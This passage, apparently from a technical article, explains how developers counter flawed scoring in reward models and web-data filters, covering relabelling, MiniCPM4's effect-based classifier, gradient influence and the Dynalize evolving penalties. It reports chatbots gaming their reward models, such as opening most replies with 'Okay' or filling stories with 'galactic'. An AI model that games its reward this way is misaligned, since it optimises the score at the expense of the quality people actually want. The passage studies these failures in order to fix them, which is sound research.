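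Baldo and colleagues tried something similar with their counselling model. During training, a language model had identified 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. They built about 15,000 new pairs of answers, each containing a high-scoring answer with none of these habits and an answer with at least one of them. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs together with its original 30,000 examples.

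The chatbot trained against the new reward model improved and then got worse, as before. Most of the habits it exploited were new, which suggests that the retraining had fixed many of the old ones. Neither change showed in the reward model's accuracy on test data, which was 78.5% before the retraining and 78.6% after. The relabelling was cheap because AI models, including the old reward model, chose the preferred answers. New judgements from psychologists might have worked better.

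Relabelling should be more effective for a filter over a fixed pool than for the chatbot, because the pages don't change in response. Each round may still bring another group of flawed pages to the top, but the pool contains a limited number of these groups. A platform whose authors keep adapting is more like the chatbot and would have to keep relabelling.

### Learning from effects on training

Relabelling helps only if the labels reflect what the developer wants, and people are poor judges of which pages will help a language model. Some developers therefore measure directly how the text affects a model.

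*MiniCPM4* does this for groups of documents, by testing each group on a nearly finished model. Each test trained the model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the group. Groups that improved the model more than the usual mixture did were used as positive examples for a fastText classifier. They included highly rated web pages, textbook-style material, and the instruction data that DCLM used. The negative examples came from several web collections, which made the classifier more reliable on unfamiliar text.

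The developers then compared 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on about 100 billion tokens each:

| Training text | Average of nine tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 42.3 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.6 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 42.2 |
| MiniCPM4's selection from FineWeb | 45.9 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 |

The new filter kept FineWeb-Edu's gains on knowledge and avoided its losses on everyday reasoning, as we would expect if measured effects had corrected a bias towards school subjects. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the filters also differ in classifier type, negative examples and strictness.

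The method tests whole groups, so it can admit poor pages that belong to a helpful group. The developers also retrained the classifier on documents that its previous version had sorted into good and bad, which could reinforce its mistakes. To guard against this, they tested the text each version selected and used only classifiers whose results were stable.

Other methods estimate the effect of each document separately. The simplest estimate uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise its loss fastest. If *g* is the gradient for a document and *h* the gradient for a set of target tasks, one small training step on the document changes the loss on those tasks by about

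−η × (*g* · *h*),

where η is the size of the step. The document helps if the two gradients point in similar directions, whatever it looks like to a reader. This could explain why *DsDm*, which uses a more elaborate estimate of the same kind of effect, chose some passages that looked like nonsense. But two copies of a page get the same estimate, although the second adds little.

Measuring how training data affects performance on target tasks removes several proxies, but the tasks themselves are still a proxy. BETR beat DCLM's filter on the benchmarks BETR targeted but did worse on others. A filter that learned from measured effects could easily do the same, so its developer should keep some benchmarks out of the selection process.

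### Penalties that change during training

A reward model can't list its own flaws, but its effects on a chatbot can reveal them. The method of Baldo and colleagues, called Dynalize, looks for these flaws while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the chatbot's recent answers along with their rewards. It looks for bad habits that the higher-scoring answers share and can add one of them to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and the chatbot's reward becomes

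reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

The system removes a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it. Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling and short stories, and used separate benchmarks to estimate true quality. The story benchmark runs from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
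| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final model trained with penalties was better than the best version trained without them, even though its reward was lower. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. But two other AI judges rated the same counselling sessions and found differences at least as large.

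When the chatbot was trained against the reward model without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A person rating replies one at a time might never have marked down an opening "Okay", because it is harmless in any single reply.

Some of the gain may be superficial, because the penalties mostly targeted repetitive or long-winded language. Late in training, they raised the counselling score by 1.14 points on the criterion for natural, unrepetitive language, but by only 0.19 on clinical accuracy.

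The list of penalties can also become a flawed score of its own. A second check was supposed to keep out duplicates, but at least five of the 20 counselling penalties are for explaining too much about a technique or symptom. A reply that triggered all five would lose 2.5 points, while the average reward late in training was about 1. That could teach a counsellor to avoid explanations that patients need. No clinicians rated the final replies, so the experiment can't rule this out.

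The method finds only habits that already appear in the answers, and it needs a model to check every one of them. A developer could adapt it to a web filter with less computation by having a model read batches of top-scoring pages and suggest penalties. Because the pool of pages is fixed, the penalties would not produce new habits, so a few rounds might be enough.

### Matching the remedy to the error

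The best remedy depends on why the score is failing. The table separates random errors, systematic biases such as favoring one style, a pool that has changed since the developer collected the labels, and authors who write to raise their scores. Several entries, especially in the last column, are inferences from how the methods work, because few experiments have tested the methods under those conditions.

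| Remedy | Random error | Systematic error | Changed pool | Adapting authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by score | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Makes a higher score less valuable |
| Random draw from the top share | Limits the harm | Limits the harm if bad options are rare | Same limit, relative to the new pool | Weak once imitations are common |
| Topic quotas | No effect | Protects topics, but not styles within them | Needs new topic shares | No effect |
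| Stopping at the peak | Helps if errors are large enough to cause a fall | Helps if the gold measure detects the error | Needs new gold labels | Needs new gold labels |
| Conformal selection | Sets a suitable cutoff | Sets a suitable cutoff if the sample includes the flaw | Fails without new labels or valid weights | Fails without new labels |
| Ensembles | Reduces it | Reduces only what the scorers don't share | Little effect | Little effect if authors can fool all the scorers |
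| Relabelling the top | Small effect | Fixes flaws that the labels reveal | Works with labels from the new pool | Works until authors find another flaw |
| Learning from effects on training | Reduces it if the tests are large enough | Fixes flaws that affect the target tasks | Needs new tests | Authors can still copy what the classifier rewards |
| Evolving penalties | No effect | Fixes visible habits | Works if the checks continue | Worked on a chatbot, untested on people |

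A developer can combine these methods but can't use the same labels for all of them. Conformal selection requires a score that was fitted without the calibration documents. Labeling the top-scoring pages, retraining the classifier on them and then using them to set the cutoff would void the guarantee for two reasons: the pages aren't a random sample, and the classifier was trained on them. To set the new cutoff, the developer needs a second, random sample, which should be labeled only after the last correction to the score.
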